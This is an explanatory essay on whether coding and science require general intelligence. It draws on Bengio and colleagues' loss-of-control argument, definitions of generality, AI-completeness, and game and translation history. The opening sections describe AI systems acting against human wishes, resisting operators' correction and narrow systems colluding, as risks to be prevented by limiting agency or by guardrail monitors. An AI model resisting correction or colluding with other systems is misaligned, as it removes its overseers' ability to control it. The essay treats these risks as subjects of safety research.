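# Whether economically valuable domains such as coding and science require general intelligence

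## What would it mean for coding or science to require general intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn and perform well across a very wide range of cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Unlike people, a program that can only play chess lacks this ability, however well it plays. For most of AI's history, the programs that worked were similarly narrow, and general intelligence remained a research goal. Large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text and code, changed this because a single model can write software, summarise a court ruling and answer questions about chemistry.

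Customers value that breadth, but it worries people who work on AI safety. A system that understands computers, money and human psychology has more ways of doing harm than one that understands only chess. One proposal is therefore to build systems that are very good at one valuable task and poor at everything else. Whether this can work depends on the task. A program may be able to master software engineering or research while knowing little else, as it can master chess. But if doing such work well requires a broad understanding of the world, anyone who wants it automated will have to accept that breadth too.

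### Limiting intelligence as a safety measure

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind the proposal, although they do not adopt it. They worry about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct it. They trace this danger to agency, which they divide into three "pillars": affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence.

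Affordances are the actions open to a system. A program with a bank account and an internet connection has many more of them than one that can only print a probability. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of a chess program, which prefers winning to losing. A classifier that has only learned to estimate each label's probability has no such preference, though a developer can give it one by giving one label double weight. Intelligence covers knowledge, memory and the ability to learn and to draw inferences. All three properties come in degrees.

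Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three pillars to be dangerous in this way, so eliminating any one would mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk. A highly intelligent system with no preferences has no reason to resist its operators, and a system with strong preferences but little understanding is easy to outwit. But the argument is conceptual and doesn't specify how much a pillar must be reduced to lower the risk. This gap matters most for intelligence, which developers can at most confine, because a system with none would be useless.

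Bengio and colleagues briefly discuss how to confine an agent to a narrow domain in section 3.2.2. A developer could train a system on a limited dataset for one task, or distil it from a generalist model by training it to copy that model's outputs. Developers already build narrow systems for medicine, science and self-driving cars. Bengio and colleagues say only that people might operate such agents safely if their limited capabilities make the chance of losing control small enough, and they warn that several narrow systems could collude. They would also restrict the agent's available actions to its domain, so that a driving system can only drive a car, and have a trustworthy second AI check the actions it proposes.

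Those paragraphs don't explain which work a narrow agent could do. Driving is hard, but it is recognisably one activity. It is less clear whether a narrow agent could maintain a bank's software or plan a year of experiments. The same paper also lists programming, cybersecurity and AI research among the dangerous capabilities, alongside deception and long-term planning. Restricting an agent to one domain makes it safer only to the extent that the domain excludes such capabilities. A system competent only at code would lack skill at persuasion but could still break into computers.

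Bengio and colleagues keep intelligence in their own design and restrict the other two pillars. In their conclusion, they call building less general AI an "obvious approach" but say they hope to keep the benefits of general systems. Their "Scientist AI" would consist of a world model, which generates causal theories to explain observations, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. It would have no goals of its own, and its only action would be estimating probabilities. By their argument, removing one pillar should be enough, but they restrict two because agency comes in degrees and they want a margin for error.

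They keep the breadth partly because one intended use of the system is as a guardrail on other AI systems, and they require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards. A checker that knew only chemistry could hardly judge the plans of a general agent. This is a good argument for breadth in guardrails, but it does not show that a system that writes code or designs drugs needs the same breadth.

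### What counts as general

In 2007, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one sentence, which François Chollet, then at Google, quotes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019): "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their definition emphasizes breadth. Because a developer can make a system skilled at a given task with enough training data, Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how difficult the new tasks are given both.

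The two definitions can rank the same system very differently. Suppose a company trains an AI office assistant on a million worked examples of each of two thousand clerical tasks. The assistant prepares tax returns, schedules shifts and drafts minutes as well as a good clerk. But when the company redesigns its expenses form, the assistant needs another million examples to learn to fill it in. It ranks high if intelligence is the range of goals a system can achieve, but low if intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills.

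The gap narrows if the "wide range of environments" includes some that the designers did not foresee, because a system can succeed in those only by learning. Chollet takes the phrase to include such environments implicitly. Kriuk (2026) applies a similar distinction to large pretrained models in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a self-published monograph that deserves little weight, arguing that they cover a vast range of tasks but still rely on people to choose the prompts and tuning settings that fit them to a new one. An employer with a fixed task needs only the performance, while one who does not know what next year's tasks will be also needs the system to learn.

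Neither definition provides a threshold that separates general systems from the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that generality is a matter of degree along many dimensions, because there are so many possible goals and environments, and that any scheme for weighting these dimensions into a single score is arbitrary. Humans, for example, do badly in the deep sea and cannot sense electrical fields in water. If they are right, the claim that a job requires general intelligence is incomplete until someone specifies how much breadth the job requires and along which dimensions. A programmer may need to understand accountants but have no use for a delicate grip.

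Still, there is reason to think that breadth is more than a collection of separate skills. Humans are better than chimpanzees at shipbuilding, algebra and metalwork, and evolution can hardly have prepared humans for each of these separately. All three seem to depend heavily on some common cognitive machinery. How much of that machinery software engineering shares with, say, manipulating people is an empirical question, and the case for narrow systems depends heavily on the answer.

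### Narrow systems and specialised ones

A narrow system is competent in one domain and incapable of most tasks outside it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make a legal chess move even with a chessboard in clear view of its camera. A specialised system is one that its developers trained or tuned for one domain, even if it can also do other things. Product names obscure this difference, and understanding why it matters requires knowing roughly how developers make a language model.

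The first and largest stage is pretraining. The developer feeds text and code to a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, and repeatedly adjusts those values so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. The developer doesn't specify which facts matter. The next line depends on different things in a lease, a proof and a family quarrel, so a network that predicts all three has to learn something about each.

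After pretraining comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects example answers, such as good solutions to programming questions, and trains the model to imitate them. There are far fewer of these examples than pages in the pretraining data. They shape how the model responds and improve some of its skills, but the model keeps most of what it had already learned.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts at a task, a person or program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The method suits verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can easily check. Code is the standard example because a test suite can check thousands of attempts without anyone reading them.

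A model's breadth comes mainly from pretraining. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a model that has only learned to predict human text is not goal-directed. Developers typically add goal-directedness afterwards, by fine-tuning on instructions and by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Even without those stages, a surrounding program can put a goal into the prompt and carry out whatever the model writes.

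Developers usually build a coding model by fine-tuning a general pretrained model on programming examples and then rewarding it for passing tests. The resulting model is excellent at code, but it can also answer questions about the causes of the First World War, because the tuning added coding skill without removing other abilities. The model is specialised but not narrow, and as a safety measure the tuning has done nothing to lower the intelligence pillar. To get a narrow model, a developer must restrict the pretraining or remove abilities later, and there are several methods to try.

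### The word "AI-complete"

People suspected that some problems require the whole of intelligence long before language models existed. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" for such problems. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, defines them as problems whose solution presupposes human-level intelligence, and adds "in other words, just too hard". Its examples are seeing and using natural language as well as a human does. As evidence, it cites the failure of every attempt so far, which it attributes to the amount of context these problems seemed to need. The 1991 edition made this claim as of 1991, and a later edition repeated it with the year changed to 2003.

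Montalvo modelled the word on "NP-complete", a precisely defined term from the theory of computation. NP is, roughly, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a quick procedure can translate every other problem in the class into it. Such a translation is called a reduction. Because of these reductions, a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Richard Karp proved 21 problems NP-complete in a 1972 paper.

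People who called a problem AI-complete seldom had a formal proof. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article from the 1990s, Shapiro counts an area as AI-complete if solving it is equivalent to producing a generally intelligent program, and he supports the label with informal arguments. He argues that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would also be a complete intelligent system. This treats knowing a great deal as the same thing as being able to learn, which Chollet's definition keeps separate. Shapiro also counts vision as AI-complete if we take "interpreting" an image "broadly enough". Most of the argument depends on that condition, because the conclusion no longer follows if interpreting means finding the tumour in a scan.

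In *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (2007), Shahaf and Amir proposed a model of computation that includes a human, as a basis for classifying the hard problems of AI. In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), Yampolskiy claimed to give reductions, which are procedures for converting one problem into another. He defines a "human oracle" as a function that can return any answer that any human mind could work out. A problem is AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and if a quick procedure can convert every other problem the oracle can solve into it. By this definition, the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation, is AI-complete because a judge can put any problem to the machine as a question.

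Yampolskiy also classes programming as AI-hard, meaning at least as hard as an AI-complete problem. He defines programming as turning a description in ordinary language into a program that meets every stated and unstated requirement. His proof is that a machine that could carry out any programming assignment could pass the Turing test, because for each remark by the judge, one could ask it to write a program that replies as an average human would.

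Some reductions do exist, then, but they prove little about actual jobs. They rely on a human oracle, a stand-in for whatever people can do, whereas the theory of NP starts from an exactly defined class. The result about programming also depends on allowing every conceivable assignment. The program in the proof only has to print one sentence, and all the difficulty lies in knowing which sentence, which is a conversation problem contained in the specification. A developer of payroll software does not get that assignment. Yampolskiy excludes chess from the AI-complete problems because a starting position cannot hold enough information to encode an arbitrary question, and a sufficiently restricted kind of programming might be excluded for the same reason. For actual occupations, "AI-complete" remains an analogy, because nobody has shown by reduction that a system able to do a chemist's work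 could do everything else.

### Three meanings of "require"

The claim that software engineering requires general intelligence may be about what is possible, how training works, or prices.

In its strict form, the claim that coding or science requires general intelligence means that no system without general intelligence could do the work at all. One narrow program that did the work would refute it. Supporting it is harder, because decades of failure show only that nobody has yet found a narrow method. If the strict claim is true of some domain, the plan to build safe narrow systems cannot succeed there.

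A training requirement is weaker. It means that a narrow system could do the work in principle, but known training methods reach that level of competence only by building a general system. Better methods might change this, so the claim depends on which methods exist at the time. Suppose a developer trains a general model and then distils from it a small one that codes equally well and can do nothing else. The small model refutes the strict requirement but not the training requirement, since the developer had to build the general model first. Customers get a narrow system, but the developer still has the general one, with whatever risk it carries. Bengio and colleagues mention distillation and training on limited data in the same sentence, but only training on limited data avoids creating a general system at any point.

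Under a cost requirement, developers can build a narrow system, but a general one does the same work more cheaply because its training cost is spread over thousands of uses. Companies will then buy breadth they do not need, unless a law, an insurer or a cautious customer offsets the price difference. This is much better for the safety proposal than a strict requirement, even though everyone may use general models in both cases.

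"Coding" and "science" are no more precise than "require". Either word can mean a task, such as writing a function to a given specification, or an occupation, which combines many tasks with deciding which ones need doing, handling unplanned problems and answering for the result. Chollet says that skill at a task is the right measure of a system if and only if the whole aim is to handle the task as first specified, and that it falls short once the system must deal with situations its creator did not anticipate. He also quotes a 1958 remark by R. M. Friedberg, an early machine learning researcher, that to have a machine practise a profession, people must either reduce the profession to a science so exact that they can tell the machine precisely how to proceed, or build a machine that can manage without being told. Tasks can often be described that exactly, but occupations mostly have not been.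 The tasks alone can still be worth a great deal of money.

### Translating a contract

Suppose a German manufacturer wants its supply contract translated into English. The contract contains the word *grundsätzlich*, which often means "fundamentally" in conversation but in legal German usually means that a rule has exceptions. Translating it as "always" would change what the parties owe each other.

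*AI-Complete*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum by Alex_Altair and Costanza R, gives the usual reason for thinking that translation needs general intelligence: understanding arbitrary language seems to take broad general knowledge. Contracts are more limited because they repeat their formulas, and a program with enough paired examples could learn the legal sense of *grundsätzlich* without any idea of what a factory is. But a contract's annexes might contain the specification of a reactor pump or a touring musician's catering demands, so a system might have to know about almost anything to translate every possible contract. Translating standard supply contracts in one industry takes far less knowledge, and a strict requirement for general intelligence looks doubtful there.

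Even if a narrow contract translator is possible, somebody still has to train it. Many contracts are confidential, so examples paired with translations may be scarce, and a network trained on only a few thousand of them might well translate badly. The obvious remedy is to fine-tune a general pretrained model on the pairs. The resulting model is specialised but not narrow, because it can still do unrelated tasks such as writing a limerick. If nobody can reach the same quality without starting from a general model, contract translation has a training requirement.

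Or suppose that a software company offers a narrow translator of equal quality. The manufacturer would have to buy and maintain it, then buy something else for its correspondence and spreadsheets. It already pays for a general model that handles all of these and translates contracts for a few cents more. It uses the general model because that is cheaper, even though a narrow system could translate the contracts equally well.

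All of that concerns the task of turning one text into another, but a legal translator's job includes more. She notices that clause 14 contradicts clause 3 and calls to ask which one the parties meant. She finds out which country's courts would hear a dispute, because the answer can determine which of two English terms is right. When a new statute changes the meaning of a standard phrase, she reads the statute once and adjusts, before there are any translated examples to learn from. Chollet's efficiency matters more there than how much she already knows. The manufacturer could automate the text-to-text task completely and still need her, or a system that can do what she does when the call turns up something unexpected.

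## Which tasks once thought to need general intelligence were solved without it?

Since the 1950s, researchers have claimed that general intelligence is needed for tasks such as chess, translation, Go and working out what a pronoun refers to. Enough time has passed to check these claims.

### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three pioneers of AI, wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, the three wrote a chess program in the late 1950s, and Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In 1973 Newell was still listing the abilities people use in chess, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. According to Chollet, researchers assumed that a chess program would need these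 general abilities too.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would need general intelligence, and that it might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to talk about poetry.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997. It searched through possible moves and replies, scored the resulting positions, and chose the move that guaranteed the best score against the opponent's strongest replies. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that its 480 special chips examined 126 million positions a second on average during the longer searches of that match. The score combined over 8,000 features of a position, such as the safety of the king, and people adjusted how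 much each one counted. An earlier version with about 6,400 features had lost to Kasparov in 1996. Between the two matches, the team worked mostly on the scoring and added some features to fix faults that Kasparov and a grandmaster consultant had exposed.

After the 1996 match between Kasparov and Deep Blue, the computer scientist Ernest Davis already considered Hofstadter's prediction disproved. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, he points out that Deep Blue could not even answer the question "What is checkmate?" He still thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, working out the machine's weaknesses and exploiting them. A year later, this was no longer enough to win. Davis had allowed for that possibility, and maintained that a reasoner who can abstract is far more adaptable than one who can't. That may well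 be true, but chess turned out not to need much adaptability.

### Go

After Deep Blue's victory, people made the same argument about Go, in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) explained why Deep Blue's method would fail. A Go player typically has about 200 possible moves per turn, against 35 in chess, so a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead. Even then it would have trouble telling which positions were good, because a single stone can turn a strong-looking structure into a lost one. David Fotland, who had written one of the best Go programs, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless" for the game and said that a program had to play smart, like a person. The astrophysicist Piet Hut thought that a computer might need a hundred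 years to beat the best humans. The article concluded that such a win would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as real intelligence.

In *Forget chess*, the chess news site ChessBase instead predicted that number-crunching would probably succeed at Go before anyone simulated intuition, as had happened with chess.

In 2016 Google's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and both sides were partly right. AlphaGo did recognise patterns, as Fotland had said a program must, but it learned them from millions of moves by human players and then from games against itself, and it combined them with a great deal of search. In other ways it was little like a person. In a follow-up article that the Deccan Herald reprinted, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said AlphaGo could not generalise even to similar games with different rules. Hut admitted he had been "way off", and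 the journalist withdrew his claim about what a victory would mean.

AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero did without the human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it only the rules. A neural network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability for each move, *p*, and a forecast of the game's result, *v*. A search uses both to explore promising lines of play and returns a better set of move probabilities, *π*. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, when the rules determine the result, *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's internal values, *θ*, to reduce this quantity:

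*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result, the second penalises the network for preferring moves other than those the search chose, and the third discourages extreme internal values. Both targets, *z* and *π*, come from the program's own play and the rules of the game, so only computing power limits the supply of training examples. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and updated the network 700,000 times, on 4,096 positions each time. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program. The fully trained version lost none of the 100 games in a match against Stockfish, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

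Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and the copy that had mastered chess could not play Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a game program could be both general and strong, but only the training method was general. This is encouraging for someone who wants safe narrow systems, because a method can be reusable while everything it produces stays narrow.

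### Buying skill

According to Chollet, so many well-informed people got this wrong because they reasoned from the human case. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and we can safely infer that she could have learned many other things. That inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill in some other way.

He describes two other ways, which he says let developers "buy" as much skill as they like at a task they know in advance. One is to build in knowledge, as IBM did with Deep Blue, and the other is to supply more training data. His extreme example is a lookup table that stores situations with the right action for each. Given a new situation, the table returns the action stored for the most similar one. With enough entries, spread densely enough over everything that can happen, such a table could master any video game.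 It would still be unable to play a different game, however many entries were added for the first.

An old objection to this sort of argument is that critics deny a computer is thinking whenever it does something impressive, as the writer Pamela McCorduck observed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly distrust "human-level intelligence" as a standard, partly because chess came to count for less as a sign of intelligence once machines mastered it. Chollet replies that the critics were right, because the intelligence belonged to the researchers, who produced the chess program much as a mathematician produces a written proof. His reply fits Deep Blue better than AlphaZero, which worked out its chess knowledge for itself. But the safety proposal doesn't depend on who deserves the credit, because in both cases the developers got superhuman chess from a system that could do nothing else.

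Chollet also sees a limit to the skill developers can get from training data. The data must cover the possible situations densely, which he considered impractical for valuable real-world work. In 2019 he gave the example of a car that can drive itself anywhere, for which 30 million training situations had not been enough when a network learned only to imitate the right responses. Waymo has since carried paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, though only within areas it has prepared for and using more than imitation. The limit therefore seems to depend on money, methods, and how far a company can restrict the task.

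Gaps in what a system has learned matter most when someone is looking for them. OpenAI trained a system called Five on 45,000 years' worth of play in a reduced version of the video game Dota 2, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Five beat top players. But when OpenAI let the public play against it, it took only days for people who were not champions to find reliable ways to win, much as Kasparov had done against Deep Blue in 1996.

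### Translation

In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had been one of the first full-time researchers in machine translation, argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finds it. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for a small child. Readers choose the enclosure without noticing, because they know roughly how big boxes and pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could do the same, and he dismissed the idea of giving a machine a universal encyclopedia as a fantasy. He recommended that people and machines share the work of translation.

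Developers improved machine translation without giving programs encyclopedic knowledge of the world. Around 1990, IBM researchers had a program estimate which English and French words correspond by comparing matching sentences in the Canadian parliament's bilingual proceedings. Google launched a translation service based on similar statistical methods in 2006 and began replacing them with neural networks in 2016. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in *Attention Is All You Need*. They tested it mainly on translation and trained their English–German version solely on about 4.5 million sentence pairs. Such a network can translate English into German but can't answer questions about the sentences it translates, so it is narrow.

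These narrow systems took over a large and valuable part of translation but left the full task unsolved. Hundreds of millions of people were using Google's by 2016. Strictly speaking, that does not refute Bar-Hillel, whose claim was about high-quality translation without human help. The neighbouring words usually give a program enough clues to guess the right sense of "pen". Someone reading a foreign news page can tolerate an occasional wrong guess, but someone signing a contract can't.

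The translation systems also depended indirectly on general intelligence, because human translators who understood the texts had produced the sentence pairs used for training. They illustrate Chollet's point that enough training data can produce skill at a task without general intelligence. They could gain little skill this way for two languages with few translations between them.

General language models then overtook the narrow systems. By 2024, human judges at WMT, the field's yearly contest, placed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model, in the top group for most of the language pairs they assessed. One would expect this if the remaining errors were mostly of Bar-Hillel's kind, since a model trained on text about toys and furniture can partly infer what fits inside a playpen. Useful translation therefore had no strict requirement for general intelligence. The best translation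 may have a training requirement, but it is hard to be sure because developers had less reason to keep improving narrow translators once general models did the job.

### Winograd schemas

Most people are bad at chess and Go, and nobody thinks them less intelligent for it. But almost everyone knows that "it" refers to the trophy in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." If we change "large" to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. A program that translates the sentence into French has to know which noun is meant, because *trophée* is masculine, *valise* is feminine, and the French pronoun must match the gender of the noun it refers to.

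In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. It uses pairs of sentences that differ by only a word or two, which changes the answer. He called the pairs Winograd schemas, after the researcher Terry Winograd. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), two of whom helped create the test, recount its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a crude trick such as always picking the nearer noun scores 50 per cent on average. People score around 95 per cent. Levesque and his colleagues also tried to exclude sentences that a program could solve by word association. For example, they would have rejected one about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going so "fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. The remaining sentences seemed to need common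 sense about sizes, gratitude, parties and much else.

Programs did poorly on the Winograd schema test for several years. Six systems entered a competition in 2016, and most relied on hand-written knowledge that covered only published examples. On 60 new pronoun problems, the best entry scored 58 per cent and the hand-built systems did no better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first better-than-chance result on the main collection of schemas came in 2018, at 57.1 per cent. By November 2019 the best score was 90.1 per cent.

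RoBERTa, the language model that succeeded on Winograd schemas, was pretrained broadly and then fine-tuned on similar puzzles. Narrow methods had failed on the schemas for years, while broad pretraining worked soon after researchers tried it. This is what we would expect if the task required broad training, so the schemas, unlike chess and Go, are not evidence against such a requirement.

They are weak evidence for a strict requirement, though, because RoBERTa was hardly a general intelligence. It had learned to fill in missing words and needed separate fine-tuning for each new kind of task. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that solving the schemas shows neither intelligence nor reliable common sense. Some of the questions were too easy, and in a standard set of 273 sentences, other researchers found 37 that a program could solve by association. When Elazar and colleagues tightened the scoring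 and corrected for such flaws, the models' performance dropped significantly. These findings concern models up to about 2022, and today's are far more capable, but the findings still show that a system could pass the test with much less understanding than the test's creators intended.

Hofstadter had predicted this in February 2011, when he emailed Davis to warn that the challenge would only attract clever engineers, who would find tricks for one very narrow kind of problem without advancing language understanding. He had once expected that a champion chess program would want to talk about poetry, but he now thought a language puzzle could be solved with very little intelligence. Kocijan and colleagues say that he was correct, but the engineers succeeded by training on an enormous quantity of text about everything, which is far from a narrow trick.

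### When narrow systems succeed

Four features of chess and Go made them easier to solve without general intelligence. Their rules are fixed and complete, so a program can work out exactly what a move leads to without knowing anything about the world outside the board. Epstein (1999) writes in *Game Playing* that unambiguous rules make playing to win a well-defined problem. It is easy to check a result, because the same rules determine who won. A program can generate its own examples by playing itself. Finally, the game a chess program faces today is the same one it faced last year.

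No set of rules determines what a good translation is, and the automatic checks that developers used, which compare a program's output with a human translation, are rough. Words also change their meaning, though slowly. Translation programs made up for these weaknesses by learning from a huge stock of examples that people had already produced for other reasons. Protein structure prediction also had such a stock. Deep Blue learned relatively little from examples and relied instead on exact rules, very fast search and a great deal of expert knowledge. The conditions can thus substitute for one another to some extent, and a system that meets them only partly may still be good enough to sell.

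Winograd schemas have a fixed format and answers that are trivial to check, but there were too few examples to cover the knowledge they test. Davis, who wrote most of the original collection, could produce only about three an hour, and the total stayed below 300. Each schema drew on a different piece of everyday knowledge, so learning about trophies and suitcases did little to prepare a program for a question about an ungrateful student. Later researchers paid online workers to write about 44,000 similar puzzles, many of them flawed, and even then the systems that did well had started from broad pretraining.

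### How far the record generalises

The tasks solved by narrow systems are not a fair sample, so they don't show that people always overestimate how much intelligence a task needs, or that coding and science will also be solved without general intelligence. Researchers chose chess and Go as challenges largely because the rules were clear and anyone could see who had won, and those features also help narrow systems. Kocijan and colleagues note a tension between making a test easy to score and making its results conclusive. Work in which success is hard to define seldom became a public contest, so it is missing from the list of solved tasks.

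The record is also distorted because people remember failed predictions better than correct ones. They retell the hundred-year forecast for Go because it failed. Hardly anyone retells the prediction that a machine would need broad knowledge to hold an open-ended conversation, which has so far been right, since the systems that now do this well are broad language models.

The record is also biased against narrow systems, which have had few recent successes with language partly because few teams have tried to build them. Since about 2019, teams with a hard language problem have been able to start from a general pretrained model, so few have had reason to spend years on a narrow alternative. Translation is the only one of the four tasks here on which people invested heavily in both approaches, and its narrow systems became useful but later fell behind general ones.

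A task does not necessarily require general intelligence from a machine just because people use theirs to do it. Chess and Go turned out not to require it, and Winograd schemas required less than this reasoning suggested. The claim that another kind of work requires general intelligence needs a better reason, such as rules that nobody can write down, results that take years to judge, or the shortage of training data that the AI researcher Richard Ngo sees in many jobs.

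## Does acting well in a domain require a model of the wider world?

A chess program has to predict how a move will change the board. Software engineering and research may similarly require predicting how an action will affect customers, colleagues or a cell culture. If so, doing that work well requires a broad world model, an internal representation of the world that lets a system predict the effects of its actions. A system with such a model would hardly be narrow. Two theorems are relevant, though the older one proves much less than its title suggests.

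### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, study regulators, which respond to a system in order to control an outcome. An airport's control tower, for example, responds to the positions of aircraft. They define a good regulator as one that makes the outcome as predictable as possible, and they measure unpredictability by entropy:

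*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*)

Here *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs and highest if all outcomes are equally likely.

According to the theorem, the simplest of the best regulators always responds to a given state of the system in the same way. Suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. It could lower the entropy by shifting towards whichever outcome is already more common overall, so it cannot be one of the best regulators. In each state, then, all the responses that a best regulator uses must lead to the same outcome, and dropping all but one of them makes the regulator simpler without changing the outcome.

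Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its responses are a function of the system's states, and they infer that a successful brain must learn by forming models of its environment. But this is a very weak sense of "model", because different states can share a response. If a shopkeeper wants a door to stay shut in all weathers, the best regulator is a bolt. It does the same thing in rain, wind and sunshine, but by this definition it is a model of the weather. Their sense of "good" is just as weak. It requires only that the outcome be predictable, so a jammed heater that keeps a room at a steady 40 degrees counts as a good regulator.

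*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) adds that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, so the regulator never has to infer it. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) concludes that the theorem provides no evidence that agents need internal models, because its definition of an internal model also covers systems that don't use one. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) offers a replacement theorem about how an observer can interpret a successful regulator, rather than what the regulator contains.

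Wentworth also proves a more useful version, in which a system receives some data and must choose what to store before it learns which of many problems it has to solve. If the problems are varied enough, and the system solves each one as well as possible while storing as little as possible, then what it stores must be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the state of the world, given the data. Similarly, a traveller who won't learn her destination until she gets to the airport has to remember the forecast for every city she might fly to.

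### A theorem about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a much stronger result. Their environment has finitely many states. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to state *s′* with a fixed transition probability, *P*. The agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of approximately correct estimates of the transition probabilities.

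The simplest goals require some state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals chain these together, and a goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its chain. "Go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher" has depth 2. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine or fetch an engineer. The goal's depth is then the depth of its longest chain.

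Richens and colleagues assume that the agent is competent, but assume nothing about how it works inside or how it was trained. Competent means that for every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times that of the best possible agent. This is a regret bound, where regret means the shortfall from the best achievable result. If the best agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and *δ* is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

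The theorem states that the agent's choices then determine a world model. An observer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can recover them approximately by giving the agent various goals and noting what it does. The information must therefore be in the agent's policy, the rule that links its situation and goal to an action.

Suppose a robot is familiar with a door that sticks. The door opens on 70 per cent of pushes and then swings shut, but an observer doesn't know this figure. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can light a red lamp and then have the door open at most *k* times in ten pushes, or light a green lamp and then have the door open more than *k* times. Lighting a lamp commits the robot to one of these outcomes, so a competent robot has to choose the more likely one.

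| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Better lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | green |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | green |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | red |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | red |

The observer tries each value of *k* in turn and sees the robot switch from green to red at 7. The recovery formula subtracts a half from 7 and divides by the number of pushes, 10, which gives an estimate of 0.65. With 100 pushes the switch comes at 70, and the estimate is 0.695. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole model.

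A less competent robot gives a rougher answer. If *δ* is 0.4, it may still choose green at *k* = 7, because 0.38 is more than 60 per cent of 0.62. At 8 it has to choose red. The observer would then estimate 0.75. In general, Richens and colleagues prove that the policy determines an estimate whose error is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

A goal with ten pushes has a depth of 21, because the lamp counts as one subgoal and each push counts as two. For a perfect robot and this door, the bound on the model's error is about 0.145 at that depth and falls to 0.046 at depth 201. Agents that can achieve longer goals must therefore have more accurate models.

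The bound is much less informative about rare events. Suppose one push in a thousand sets off an alarm. Over 100 pushes, the best bet is that the alarm never sounds, which would also be the best bet if there were no alarm. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent must know about rare events to perform well at such depths, though these events may matter most to an employer in banking or medicine.

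The result also does not apply to agents that plan only one step ahead. To open the door at the next step, the robot only has to know that pushing works better than waiting, not whether pushing works 70 per cent of the time or 20. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a one-step agent, even a perfect one, cannot be used to infer bounds on any transition probability.

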